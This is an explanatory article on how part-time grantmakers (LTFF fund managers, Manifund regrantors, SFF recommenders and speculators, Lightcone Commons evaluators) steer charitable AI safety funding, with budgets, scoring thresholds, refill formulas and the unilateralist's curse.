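# Regrantors, part-time fund managers and recommenders in AI safety funding

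## What are these roles, and how much money do they steer?

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Charitable donors pay for much of the work done outside AI companies and governments. Few donors have time to study every researcher or organization that asks for money, so they rely on other people's judgement. Large foundations have employees to judge grants, but several of the field's best-known funds rely on people who do it alongside other jobs, many of them researchers, writers or heads of nonprofits. These people can be called *part-time grantmakers*.

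Four bodies work mainly this way. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a pooled fund that ran from 2017 to August 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has organized the giving of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn since 2019. Manifund, an online platform launched in 2023, lets ordinary donors and appointed experts fund projects in public. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 so that many donors could use the SFF's method together.

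### From donor to grantee

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended that $140,000 of Tallinn's money go to the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, a small research group. That year's round had twelve part-time *recommenders*. For each application they evaluated, they specified how much good another dollar would do, given the money the project would already have. Software combined these valuations using a method called the S-process, and Tallinn could adjust the results before setting the final amounts. According to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, $47,000 of the laboratory's total came from recommenders on the round's Main Track, $71,000 from those on its Freedom Track, and $22,000 from a simulated recommender that averages everyone's valuations.

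Tallinn's money went to the laboratory through Ashgro, Inc., the recipient on paper, because of charity law. The recommenders never held it. In the United States, a charity is an organization that qualifies under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts to it from taxable income, and in return it must spend the money on charitable purposes. Many young research groups lack this status, and individuals cannot have it, so they can use a *fiscal sponsor*, an established charity that receives a grant on a project's behalf and oversees how the project spends it. Ashgro was the receiving charity for eight entries on the SFF's 2025 list. The Good Forever Foundation did the same for the research of one person, James Payor, to whom the round assigned $202,000.

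Other funders route the dollar differently. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) describes the LTFF managers' choices as recommendations to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that housed the fund. CEA would check each one against its charitable objectives before paying. On Manifund, the dollar stays in a budget assigned to one expert until that expert commits it to a project, subject to a legal check. Lightcone Commons lets the donor choose the route. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) explains that a nonprofit can pass on charitable gifts, a company can sign contracts with recipients that are not charities, or the donor can pay everyone directly. In each case, the part-time grantmaker makes a judgement after the donor has set money aside and before a legal entity pays it out.

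### Fund managers, regrantors and recommenders

The roles differ in how much one person's judgement determines a grant. A *fund manager* decides with a committee, while a *regrantor* decides alone, within a budget. A *recommender* supplies valuations, which a procedure combines with other people's.

In February 2026, five Manifund regrantors gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, a group that studies how the world might handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists $200,000 from Neel Nanda, who had asked Forethought to apply, $100,000 from Ethan Perez, $50,000 from Alexandra Bates, and smaller sums from Lauren Mangla and Ryan Kidd. Each chose their own amount, without a vote. If the same five people had sat on the LTFF's committee, they would have had to agree on one sum, which the committee did in 2019 through a mixture of independent voting and discussion.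 If they had been SFF recommenders, each would have stated what successive dollars to Forethought were worth, compared with dollars to every other project they had evaluated. An algorithm would then have worked out the grant by "taking turns", as the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) put it, allocating money on behalf of one recommender after another according to each one's priorities.

The roles overlap. Besides its recommenders, the SFF has about 40 "speculators", who act much like regrantors because each has a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for fast grants. Lightcone Commons, which calls its recommenders "evaluators", also lets donors give budgets to "direct grantors". Some people work for more than one program. Richard Ngo is both a Manifund regrantor and a Lightcone Commons evaluator, and Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz have evaluated grants for both the SFF and Lightcone Commons.

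All of them differ from the *program officer*, a salaried employee of a foundation who investigates possible grants and proposes them to the foundation's leadership. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, employs the most program officers in AI safety. Its staff usually find grants through their own research rather than waiting for applications. They also shape the projects they fund. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving's leaders took pride in cases where grantmakers had pressed grantees to come back with bigger plans.

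Coefficient's grantmakers also move far more money per person than regrantors or SFF recommenders. In a recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient told applicants that a new AI grantmaker would likely move more than $30 million in the first year. Recruiters have reason to choose an attractive number, but this one is plausible. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient has 43 grant staff on AI-focused teams and plans to allocate about $1 billion in 2026, or about $23 million per person. The 14 regrantors who made grants on Manifund between April 2025 and June 2026 moved a total of $2.0 million. SFF recommenders, who work part-time, come closer to Coefficient's figure. Twelve of them helped the fund's main 2026 round recommend $63.13 million, or about $5 million each.

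Grantmakers in this field want *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. A regrantor who pays for a project that a foundation was about to fund mostly saves the foundation money. Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship at the magazine *Asterisk* in June 2025 partly because the project had "fallen through the cracks of the existing funding ecosystem". If Nanda was right, the fellowship might not have run at that scale, or at all, without the grant. Such claims are hard to check because nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant.

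### Why donors turned to part-timers

When the LTFF started in 2017, few other funders made grants in AI safety, as one of its managers recalled in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). Many people who needed funding needed only a little, and small grants suit large institutions badly because investigating a grant takes staff time whether it is for $25,000 or $2 million. Yet a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project runs, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), the announcement of the LTFF's successor. Large funders also have trouble finding small projects. A foundation's *deal flow*, the fundable projects that reach it, tends to favour organizations with a public profile, while knowledge of promising students and unfinished ideas is scattered among the researchers who work near them. The LTFF therefore relied largely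 on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time on the same kinds of work as its grantees.

### The money

The table compares the four bodies with Coefficient. Most of its figures come from Manifund's bulletin, as of November 1, 2026, and several are estimates.

| Body | Who decides | Moved in 2025 | 2026 | Part-time grantmakers | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | Committee of fund managers | $1.2M | $1.5M before closing | Several | 1, at its successor |
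| Manifund | Each regrantor alone; other donors choose for themselves | $6M (regrantors: about $2M) | $8M expected | 14 active regrantors | About 2 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Algorithm combines recommenders' valuations; funders adjust | $35M | $64M | 12 recommenders, about 40 speculators | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | Algorithm combines evaluators' rankings; funders choose whom to follow | None | About $45M expected, first round | 15 evaluators | 2 |
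| Coefficient Giving | Salaried program officers and leadership | $409M | About $1B expected | None counted | About 75 on AI safety |

The LTFF, Manifund and the SFF together moved about $42 million in 2025, roughly a tenth of what Coefficient gave. With Lightcone Commons added, the 2026 figure is about $119 million, nearly three times as much and 12% of Coefficient's expected $1 billion. Across the whole field, the funders in Manifund's bulletin gave some $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, with a little double counting where one funder gives through another. The four bodies' share of those totals falls from about 7% to about 6%.

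Even these shares overstate how much money the part-timers steer. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that about 86% of the SFF's 2025 money went to AI, with the rest going to other causes. Two-thirds of the money that moved through Manifund came from donors who chose projects themselves, without a regrantor. Correcting for both brings the 2025 total closer to $33 million.

The figures for Coefficient are also rough. Its $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, including engineered pandemics, so it is too high for AI alone. The $409 million is too low, because it is based on a public grants list that omits some of Coefficient's largest AI grants. The 2026 list, for example, omits a $160 million grant to an organization named Resolution, which is more than the four part-time bodies together expect to move that year.

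Salaried staff also control much of the new money elsewhere. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had made no AI safety grants by the end of 2025, and Manifund expects it to give about $250 million in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, aimed for $200 million, up from $60 million. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, and the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, each plan to give up to about $100 million. The successor fund's announcement cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give across all causes. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave depends on AI companies selling shares to the public.

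Part-time grantmakers account for a much larger share of grants than of dollars. In 2025 the SFF recommended 88 grants, the LTFF made 20, and donors and regrantors on Manifund backed 144 projects, for a total of 252, compared with 232 from Coefficient. The average grant was about $1.8 million from Coefficient, $390,000 from the SFF, and $14,000 from a Manifund regrantor. Someone with a three-month project and no organization was more likely to get their first funding from a part-time grantmaker.

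That advantage shrank in 2026. BlueDot Impact, a training organization with salaried staff, made about 1,250 small grants from January through October, far more than the four bodies combined. The LTFF's successor also has a full-time head.

The money comes from very few people. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, although its *2025 Letter from the CEO* counts more than $200 million that year, across all causes, from donors outside the couple's foundation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributed $2.01 million in its first round in 2019, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and for most of its history it drew almost entirely on Tallinn. In 2026 Moskovitz became the second funder of its main round, supplying $29.03 million alongside Tallinn's $34.10 million. Both also joined the first round of Lightcone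 Commons. A researcher whom Coefficient turns down can now take the same proposal to a dozen or more independent judges, but much of the money those judges steer also comes from Moskovitz.

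## How does a committee of part-time fund managers decide?

Over its lifetime, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The average grant was about $43,000. For most of that time, a committee chose the grants by scoring applications and averaging the scores.

### From one manager to a committee

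Nick Beckstead first managed the fund alone. In 2018 CEA appointed Matt Fallshaw as chair and Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu as the other managers. Beckstead stayed on as one of two outside advisers. CEA expected a team to put more effort into each decision, hear about more projects through its members' separate networks, publish fuller explanations and give more people experience of grantmaking. It thought the largest risk was that members would fail to agree or fall into bad group dynamics. CEA left its Global Development Fund with one manager as "something of a control group", but that fund worked in such a different field that CEA could learn little about AI safety grants from the comparison.

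The managers were volunteers. By December 2020 Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal had replaced Fallshaw and Zhu, and the committee still had five members. Paid staff came later. In 2023 Caleb Parikh was working full-time across EA Funds, the group of CEA funds that included the LTFF, and a second manager had become nearly full-time.

The committee also had close ties to the field's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). About 40% of the LTFF's money had come from Open Philanthropy, and Bergal worked there while chairing the fund. In 2023 EA Funds announced that the chair would step down and that it was unlikely to let anyone hold both jobs again, because it wanted to be free to fund work that Open Philanthropy found less promising.

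### The path of an application

At first the fund took applications in three rounds a year. Under Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, it began accepting them at any time. EA Funds invited requests from $1,000 to $500,000, and sometimes more. In an online Q&A, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) estimated that someone with a well-developed plan needed one to four hours to apply.

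*Our grantmaking process*, from the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, gives the clearest account of the next steps. LTFF managers announced the ARM Fund as a spin-off in 2023. As at the LTFF, one manager takes charge of each application as its "principal investigator". The investigator asks how the project would reduce risk, what the applicant has done before and what the extra money would add, and also looks for possible harm, such as research that would speed up AI development.

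Many applicants had no record in AI safety. For those with doctorates in other technical subjects, one LTFF manager described checking whether their work was impressive by the standards of their own field and talking to them and their references. Applicants also had to show in their proposals that they understood the topic they wanted to move into.

The investigator writes an assessment and scores the application from −5 to +5, where zero means no impact. Other managers can read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. At EA Funds, they had five days by default. A manager with a personal or professional tie to an applicant was expected to declare it, and colleagues considered whether that manager should sit out the vote.

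If the average score is above a set threshold, reviewers check that the grant complies with charity law. Almost all grants pass this check. The applicant then signs the paperwork with a grant administrator and receives the money. LTFF grantees also had to send CEA a report on how they had spent it.

### A threshold that moved with the money

In the April 2019 round any one manager could veto a grant. By the end of 2020 the managers were averaging scores and approving anything above 2.5, without explicitly considering how much money the fund had left.

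The Long-Term Future Fund kept the averaging rule when it moved to rolling applications, but it began using the threshold to ration money. Linchuan Zhang and Parikh described the later changes in the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, published in August 2023. They also estimated what each threshold would cost over six months, given the applications the fund was then receiving.

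| Period | Applications | Average score needed | Estimated cost over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Three rounds a year | 2.5 | No comparable estimate |
| Before November 2022 | Rolling | 2.0 | $7.5M |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | Rolling | 2.5 | $5M |
| August 2023 | Rolling | 2.9 | Between $1M and $5M |

Zhang and Parikh illustrated the thresholds with invented grants that combined features of real applications. With a threshold of 2.0, the fund might pay $10,000 for professional facilitators to teach project management to nonprofit staff. With a threshold of 2.5, it would reject that grant but might still give a recent master's graduate in machine learning $75,000 for nine months of research with a senior colleague. A typical borderline applicant was a student or recent graduate of a leading university whose mentor liked the proposed project more than the fund managers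 did. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would have passed before November 2022 and narrowly failed afterwards.

The scores were precise only near the threshold, because managers were mainly estimating whether a grant would clear it and spent little effort distinguishing good grants from outstanding ones. Scores from different years, such as the 2.5 of 2020 and the 2.5 of 2023, were not directly comparable either.

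### What averaging does

With averaged scores, one enthusiastic manager could get a grant approved when the rest of the committee was lukewarm, but one strongly opposed manager could usually block it. Suppose one of five managers gives an application 5 and the others give it 2. The average is 2.6, so the grant passes at a threshold of 2.5 but fails at 2.9. If one of the four thinks the project is harmful and gives it −3 instead, the average falls to 1.6, which is below every threshold in the table.

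A reply in the 2020 session defended the rule because it allowed an "excited minority" to make a grant that most of the committee would not have approved. The writer suggested lowering the threshold a little further. When unsure about a grant that seemed slightly harmful, at least one manager gave it a low positive score so that more confident colleagues could still get it approved.

The number of people who score an application matters as much as the threshold. The LTFF received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023, and its managers had less and less time to discuss them. In Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, one manager wrote that a single person evaluated the vast majority of grants and the chair then did a sanity check. According to another reply, two or three people usually rated an application, with more for large grants and close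 decisions. The two accounts are compatible if the chair counts as a rater.

If two managers score a grant and one gives it a 5, the other needs to give it only a 1 for the average to clear a threshold of 2.9. With five scorers, the other four would have to average about 2.4. So the lead manager's opinion came to count for much more, even though the fund kept its committee's rule. Bergal described the culture as changing from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

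### What a second opinion adds and costs

Jonas Vollmer, who ran EA Funds in 2020, argued that a committee has more varied networks and opinions than a single decision-maker, and makes more robust decisions. The managers disagreed about how much weight to give an applicant's record and endorsements, and some would fund research that no manager found convincing if either was strong. They also argued about pay. The fund normally offered 70% of what a person could earn elsewhere, which for a graduate student in computer science could be far more than the usual academic stipend. One manager thought the fund had backed too much biosecurity work and tended to score it lower than colleagues did. On a committee, this lowered the average score, whereas a sole manager could have acted on the view without opposition.

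A second opinion is most valuable when a project could do damage. If several funders can each pay for a risky project, it goes ahead as soon as the most optimistic of them says yes, even when the others have good reasons to refuse. This is called the *unilateralist's curse*. One manager estimated in 2020 that guarding against it affected less than 10% of the fund's decisions, though a larger share of those in biosecurity, policy and community building.

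There is little evidence on whether the committee chose better grants than other methods would have. In 2023 one LTFF manager guessed that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants varied more in quality than the LTFF's, with more bad grants and no sign of more outstanding ones. The manager was not a neutral judge and said the comparison was not rigorous.

Committees also have drawbacks. Vollmer noted that coordination work grows disproportionately as members join, and suggested that a larger fund might need several committees. One LTFF manager wrote in 2020 that pressure towards lower-risk grants had reduced the fund's expected value "by a lot", and gave this as a reason for having become less involved. The same manager considered Zhu's departure a great loss in this respect. Another manager thought the fund was close to neutral about risk, and said that about twice as many people complained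 that it took too much risk as complained that it took too little.

This caution probably came more from donor pressure than from the voting rule. In the April 2019 round, when any manager could veto a grant, the LTFF still made unusual grants that drew heavy criticism. Managers who have to justify their choices in public have a reason to prefer grants that outsiders can understand, and the LTFF's managers sometimes referred projects to private donors when understanding them required a lot of context. To test whether the fund should back anything that a single member was excited about, one manager suggested checking how the grants with the widest differences in scores had turned out.

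### The closure

The LTFF made 20 grants in 2025, compared with 263 in the year to March 2023. After a pause in grantmaking, it gave priority to registered charities, according to EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update*. Individuals, whom the fund had long specialised in supporting, had to wait longer.

In August 2026 the managers announced that they were stepping back and closing the fund. The manager who wrote *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gave these reasons, and warned that colleagues might not share all of them:

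- Other funders had set up large programs for the technical, policy and career grants that few had offered in 2017.
- CEA's grantmaking benefited from dedicated staff, but the author doubted that full-time grantmakers could easily develop the deep knowledge needed to spot overlooked ideas.
- The managers had other work that seemed more valuable, including Habryka's Lightcone Commons.
- Some of the grants the author most wanted to make carried legal or reputational risks for CEA, which had begun to limit what the author would consider.

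The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. The managers kept control of three-quarters of it, about $2.8 million, for existing applicants and other projects within the fund's scope. Most of that was to go through the first round of Lightcone Commons, which listed the LTFF's contribution as about $2 million, according to Manifund. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, was a seed grant for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

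This put Habryka on both sides of the transaction, as an LTFF manager and as head of the organization running the round. Lightcone waived its usual 5% fee, about $100,000 on $2 million. A reader replied that fees were a smaller problem than personal ties, because in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The managers argued that they should keep control because donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money.

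They gave a similar reason for retiring the name, arguing in the announcement that the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people and that a new team using the name would start with a reputation it had not earned. Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, also treated the successor as a new fund. The LTFF had been one of two funds whose recommendations guided Giving What We Can's own giving on catastrophic risks, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. The successor did not inherit that status because it has a different team and has not yet been evaluated, according to Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* page.

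### What replaced the committee

Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, heads the Transformative AI Fund full-time. Parikh and Catherine Low advise part-time. EA Funds wanted to repeat the recent growth of its Animal Welfare Fund, which it attributed mainly to Karolina Sarek taking a full-time role there and hiring a strong team. The launch announcement describes a small staff and doesn't mention a scoring committee.

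The fund still makes small grants and takes applications at any time. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page gives a typical grant size of $10,000 to $150,000. Unlike the LTFF, the fund supports biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI.

The new team promised a first quarterly report before the end of 2026. As of November 1, Manifund had found no report and no grants from the fund in EA Funds' public database. The database did not yet include third-quarter grants from any EA Fund, so the fund may have made grants that were not listed.

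Several LTFF managers planned to continue part-time through the ARM Fund and Lightcone Commons. The ARM Fund considers only projects that its managers find themselves. It has announced no grants on its website since it launched in 2023, but it contributed about $2 million to the first Lightcone Commons round.

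## How does one person come to hold a grant budget?

Fund managers needed high enough scores from colleagues to fund a project, but regrantors do not. Four programs have given budgets to individual part-time grantmakers in AI safety, with different rules for approving grants and refilling budgets.

### The Future Fund's trial

The FTX Future Fund ran the biggest and shortest program. It was a philanthropic arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange led by Sam Bankman-Fried. In early 2022 the fund invited about 20 people to become regrantors, and by April it had more than 100. It set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. More than 50 other people could suggest grants through a short form but had no budget.

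In its launch announcement, *The Future Fund's Regranting Program*, the fund offered regrantors budgets from $250,000 to a few million dollars, which would expire after six months. By June 2022 the smallest budgets were $100,000. Regrantors had to find projects, deal with recipients and answer for the quality of their choices. Staff checked recommendations for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, then approved them "presumptively" (Beckstead et al., *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, 2022), typically in less than 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they granted and how well, and part of the pay depended on whether fund staff later funded projects the regrantors had started.

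By mid-June regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. Eleven accounted for $23 million, including $5 million for Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model. Another 110 were for less than $50,000 each and totaled $2 million. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had spent their full budgets and received more.

The staff liked the results. Regranting took them less than half as much time per dollar as an open call for applications, and they would not otherwise have heard of most of the projects. About 80% of the money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring much to the regrantor, so the regrantors probably added more by finding projects than by judging them differently. But the staff were evaluating their own program after four months, before most of the projects had produced anything.

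They planned a fuller review for the autumn. In November 2022 FTX collapsed and the whole team resigned. In an open letter, they warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many grants it had already committed, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022).

### Manifund's pots

Manifund has run a regranting program every year since 2023. It modelled the program on the Future Fund's, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s speculation grants, and Fast Grants, which funded urgent COVID-19 research. By mid-2026, Manifund's regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, about a sixth of what the Future Fund's regrantors directed in four months.

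Donors can give to Manifund's regranting program as a whole and let Manifund divide the money. They can also add to the budget of a regrantor they trust, or nominate someone new. Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5% to cover its costs. In 2025 each regrantor started with $100,000 or more, and those whose grants impress Manifund can get top-ups.

A grant usually begins with a proposal that an applicant has posted on Manifund's website or a regrantor has asked for. A regrantor who likes it commits a sum and explains why. Manifund then reviews the grant, mainly to check that it is eligible. It can veto any grant for any reason but expects to defer to the regrantor in most cases. The recipient signs an agreement, and the money can arrive less than a week after the regrantor's decision. Anyone can see the project, the amount, the names of both parties and the regrantor's reasons. Manifund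 sends projects that need confidentiality to other funders.

Manifund advises regrantors to look for grants that are local, small and fast. A local project is one that the regrantor knows of through personal contacts and that a big foundation has probably not heard of. An organization that has raised over $1 million is usually a poor choice, because large funders should already have noticed it. Manifund prefers a grant to a student whom the regrantor mentors over one to the well-known program that arranged the mentoring.

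The 13 regrantors in the 2025 pool spent their budgets very differently. (Manifund's public list also includes a fourteenth person, who gave $100.) The grants Manifund lists for Neel Nanda add up to about $450,000, nearly half of which went to Forethought. Ryan Kidd made 38 grants, none above $20,000, and several paid for a single trip to a conference. Gavin Leech put $97,000 into a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI.

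Regrantors can also add to each other's grants without holding a meeting, which lets a project raise more than any one regrantor wants to risk. In October 2025, Nanda and Kidd each gave $20,000 and Marius Hobbhahn gave $10,000 to Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for AI models. But having several backers is a weaker check on a project than it may appear, because one regrantor may rely on another's judgement. When the research group Timaeus sought its first funding in 2023, Evan Hubinger backed it, and Rachel Weinberg and Kidd then added money partly because of his endorsement, according to Manifund.

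Regrantors can also use their budgets for loans, investments in companies, and agreements to buy finished work, all of which Manifund arranges. If a company repays a loan or its investors sell their stake, the proceeds generally go back into the regrantor's account for other uses.

Manifund set out two plans for 2026. With $2 million, it would repeat the 2025 program, giving 10 to 15 people $100,000 each and then giving more to the best of them. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others. The initial budgets in the larger plan add up to $4 million, leaving $1 million that could go to top-ups.

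Manifund also wants some regrantors to supply part of the money. Many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies, and until recently their wealth was mostly in shares they could not sell. Manifund piloted the idea with Leo Gao, who made ten grants of $10,000 each, mainly for technical safety research. Anyone with at least $50,000 to donate in 2026 can now apply to be a "self-funded regrantor". Giving through Manifund helps because many donors keep their charitable money in *donor-advised funds*, accounts that generally pay only registered charities. Manifund can pass that money on to an independent researcher or a new group, and it handles the contracts and transfers.

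More employees have been able to afford this since Anthropic sold shares to the public in autumn 2026, but their future giving still depends on the share price. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund's Austin Chen asked how exposed the field's funding would be if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Money already paid into Manifund would survive such a crash, unlike the Future Fund's promises, but there might be no money for the following year.

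### Speculators and the next round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main rounds take six to eight months, too long for a project that is about to run out of money. In 2022 the fund therefore chose its first speculators, about 20 volunteers including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022), Aaronson announced that he had $200,000 to direct and invited blog readers to apply. The group had about $4 million in all, according to the fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. By February 2025 there were twice as many speculators, with some $20 million between them.

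A speculator can approve a grant as soon as a week after the request. The grant counts as an advance on the amount recommended in the next round. If a project receives $50,000 from a speculator and the recommenders later recommend $120,000, it gets another $70,000. If they recommend only $30,000, it keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more. In the 2025 round, speculators had given projects at least $590,000 more than the recommenders later recommended for them.

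The round also decides how much the speculator can spend next. The fund records each speculation grant as an "impact future", a claim whose value depends on the recommenders' later opinion of the grant. *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* explains the calculation with a speculator named Alice, who has a budget of $200,000 and uses $50,000 of it on the Beta Institute:

1. The grant leaves Alice with $150,000.
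2. In the next round, recommenders estimate how much good each dollar to the Beta Institute does. The software defines the best dollar in the whole round as worth $1, so other dollars are worth less. Suppose Alice's $50,000 turns out to be worth $33,000 on this scale.
3. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the program, chooses a total amount for refilling speculators' budgets. The software divides this total by the combined value of all the speculation grants to get a multiplier. Suppose the multiplier is 3.
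4. Alice's budget grows by 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, to $249,000.

If the recommenders had valued the same grant at only $10,000, Alice would have got back $30,000 and ended with $180,000. With a multiplier of 3, they had to value the grant at about $16,700 for her to break even. Speculators also compete with one another, because they share a fixed total in proportion to the value of their grants. When Tallinn sets the total equal to what they have spent, a speculator's budget grows only if the recommenders value that person's grants at more per dollar than the average. A speculator who is also a recommender takes no part in valuing their own grants.

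The scheme rewards speculators for predicting what recommenders will favour. The fund acknowledges this and tells speculators they may still spend on projects the round is unlikely to value, but speculators who do so will gradually lose influence to those who predict the consensus. That works well if recommenders are right more often than the dissenters, but not if speculators are supposed to find what recommenders overlook. The word "impact" also overstates what the refill measures. Recommenders value the grant within months, often before the project has had time to succeed or fail, so the refill reflects agreement among experts more than results.

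Two things weaken the pull toward consensus. The recommenders change from round to round, so a speculator cannot learn one group's tastes and keep catering to them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a speculator who has been a recommender four times, also wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people in the SFF's process are unusually good at not gaming it and at shutting out those who try.

Speculators also decide most of which applications reach the main round. A speculation grant guarantees that recommenders will consider an application, and over 95% of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had one. Recommenders can add others themselves, but according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund they rarely do. For the main 2026 round, speculators had until May 6, two weeks after the application deadline, to make a qualifying grant. A project needs only one willing speculator, so many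 get through, and Mowshowitz and the other recommenders still had more than 200 applications to consider.

### Lightcone Commons' direct grantors

Oliver Habryka, who helped design the speculation grants, simplified the idea for Lightcone Commons, where direct grantors can spend their budgets immediately. Suppose a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round allocates it $25,000. The first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget, and the project receives the other $15,000. If the round allocates $6,000, the grantor recovers $6,000 and the project gets nothing more. If the round allocates nothing, the grantor's budget stays $10,000 lower.

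Unlike Alice, a direct grantor cannot automatically get back more than the original grant. The basic rule therefore rewards grantors for picking projects that the round will fund at all, rather than projects it will rank near the top. *Lightcone Commons* encourages funders to go beyond this rule by raising the budgets of grantors whose choices score very well and by refunding part of a grant that narrowly missed. The partial refund reduces the amount a grantor risks losing on a borderline project. Habryka describes the budgets partly as insurance that lets a team start work now, with the grantor bearing the loss if the round turns the team down.

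A project without a direct grant can enter a round on the same terms as others. Habryka limited direct grants in the first round but wants most successful applicants in later rounds to get some money within one or two weeks.

The four programs compare as follows.

| Program | Budget per person | Check before payment | What refills the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund (2022) | $100,000 to a few million | Staff screening, usually within 72 hours | Staff decision |
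| Manifund (2025) | $100,000 or more | Platform review, with a veto | Top-ups for grants Manifund likes |
| SFF speculators | Typically $400,000 | The SFF decides whether to follow the speculator | Formula using recommenders' valuations |
| Lightcone Commons direct grantors | Set by the funder | Funder's review, staff checklist or none | First dollars the next round gives the project, plus any extra from the funder |

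### The case for letting one person decide

Speed is the best-supported advantage. One Future Fund regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to pay for the student, Braden Leach, to work on biosecurity full-time. Leach had an offer from a law firm that would not wait. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, and Leach accepted the grant. An SFF round would have come months too late. Speed matters less for an established organization planning next year's budget, and Manifund itself thinks slower, richer funders serve such organizations better.

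Regrantors can also act before anyone applies. In October 2023 Joel Becker learned that Rob Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, wanted to do research but was unsure whether to ask for money. Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time. A fund that waits for applications would not have considered this grant. Having a budget does not make someone look for grants to make, though. Many Future Fund regrantors made none, even though their budgets had an expiry date.

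Manifund also argues that someone who makes a grant alone takes all the credit or blame, and it expects this to encourage bolder bets than a committee would make. This is plausible where names are public, but less so where they are not. The Future Fund did not publish its list of regrantors, and only 18 of the SFF's roughly 40 speculators had let the fund name them by February 2025. Even a named regrantor risks only reputation and the next budget, since the money is usually someone else's.

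### One willing funder

The most serious objection is the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic funder decides for everyone. It matters for projects that could do harm, such as research that makes dangerous AI easier to build. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, showed that the problem gets worse as more people can act alone, even if all of them are careful.

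Suppose a project is harmful, and each funder who looks at it has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it good. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* funders will pay is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 5% for one funder, 49% for 13 and 87% for 40. A five-person committee that required a majority would approve it about one time in a thousand.

Real regrantors would do better than this formula suggests. Few projects come before all of them, and people who read the same research and talk to each other tend to make the same mistakes. Both leave fewer chances for one outlier to say yes. Regrantors can also learn from each other's refusals. Bostrom and colleagues recommended that someone about to act alone first talk to the others, or else lean toward what the group would decide. The SFF expects speculators to tell one another about their grants, and Manifund's public proposals let anyone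 object before the money is sent, but a fellow grantmaker can't stop the grant in either case.

Staff at the Future Fund could stop a grant, and Manifund's staff can too. The Future Fund's staff found few proposals that looked harmful, but they admitted that their caution may also have made them miss some good ones. Lightcone Commons offers less protection against harmful grants. A funder can let grants go out with no review, and nobody can block another funder's grant, although Lightcone may decline to handle the payment. Habryka chose this so that people who disagree strongly could still share the platform and split the cost of projects they both like. This makes sense when they disagree about which research is useful, but it is harder to defend when some participants think a project is dangerous, because they can only criticize it.

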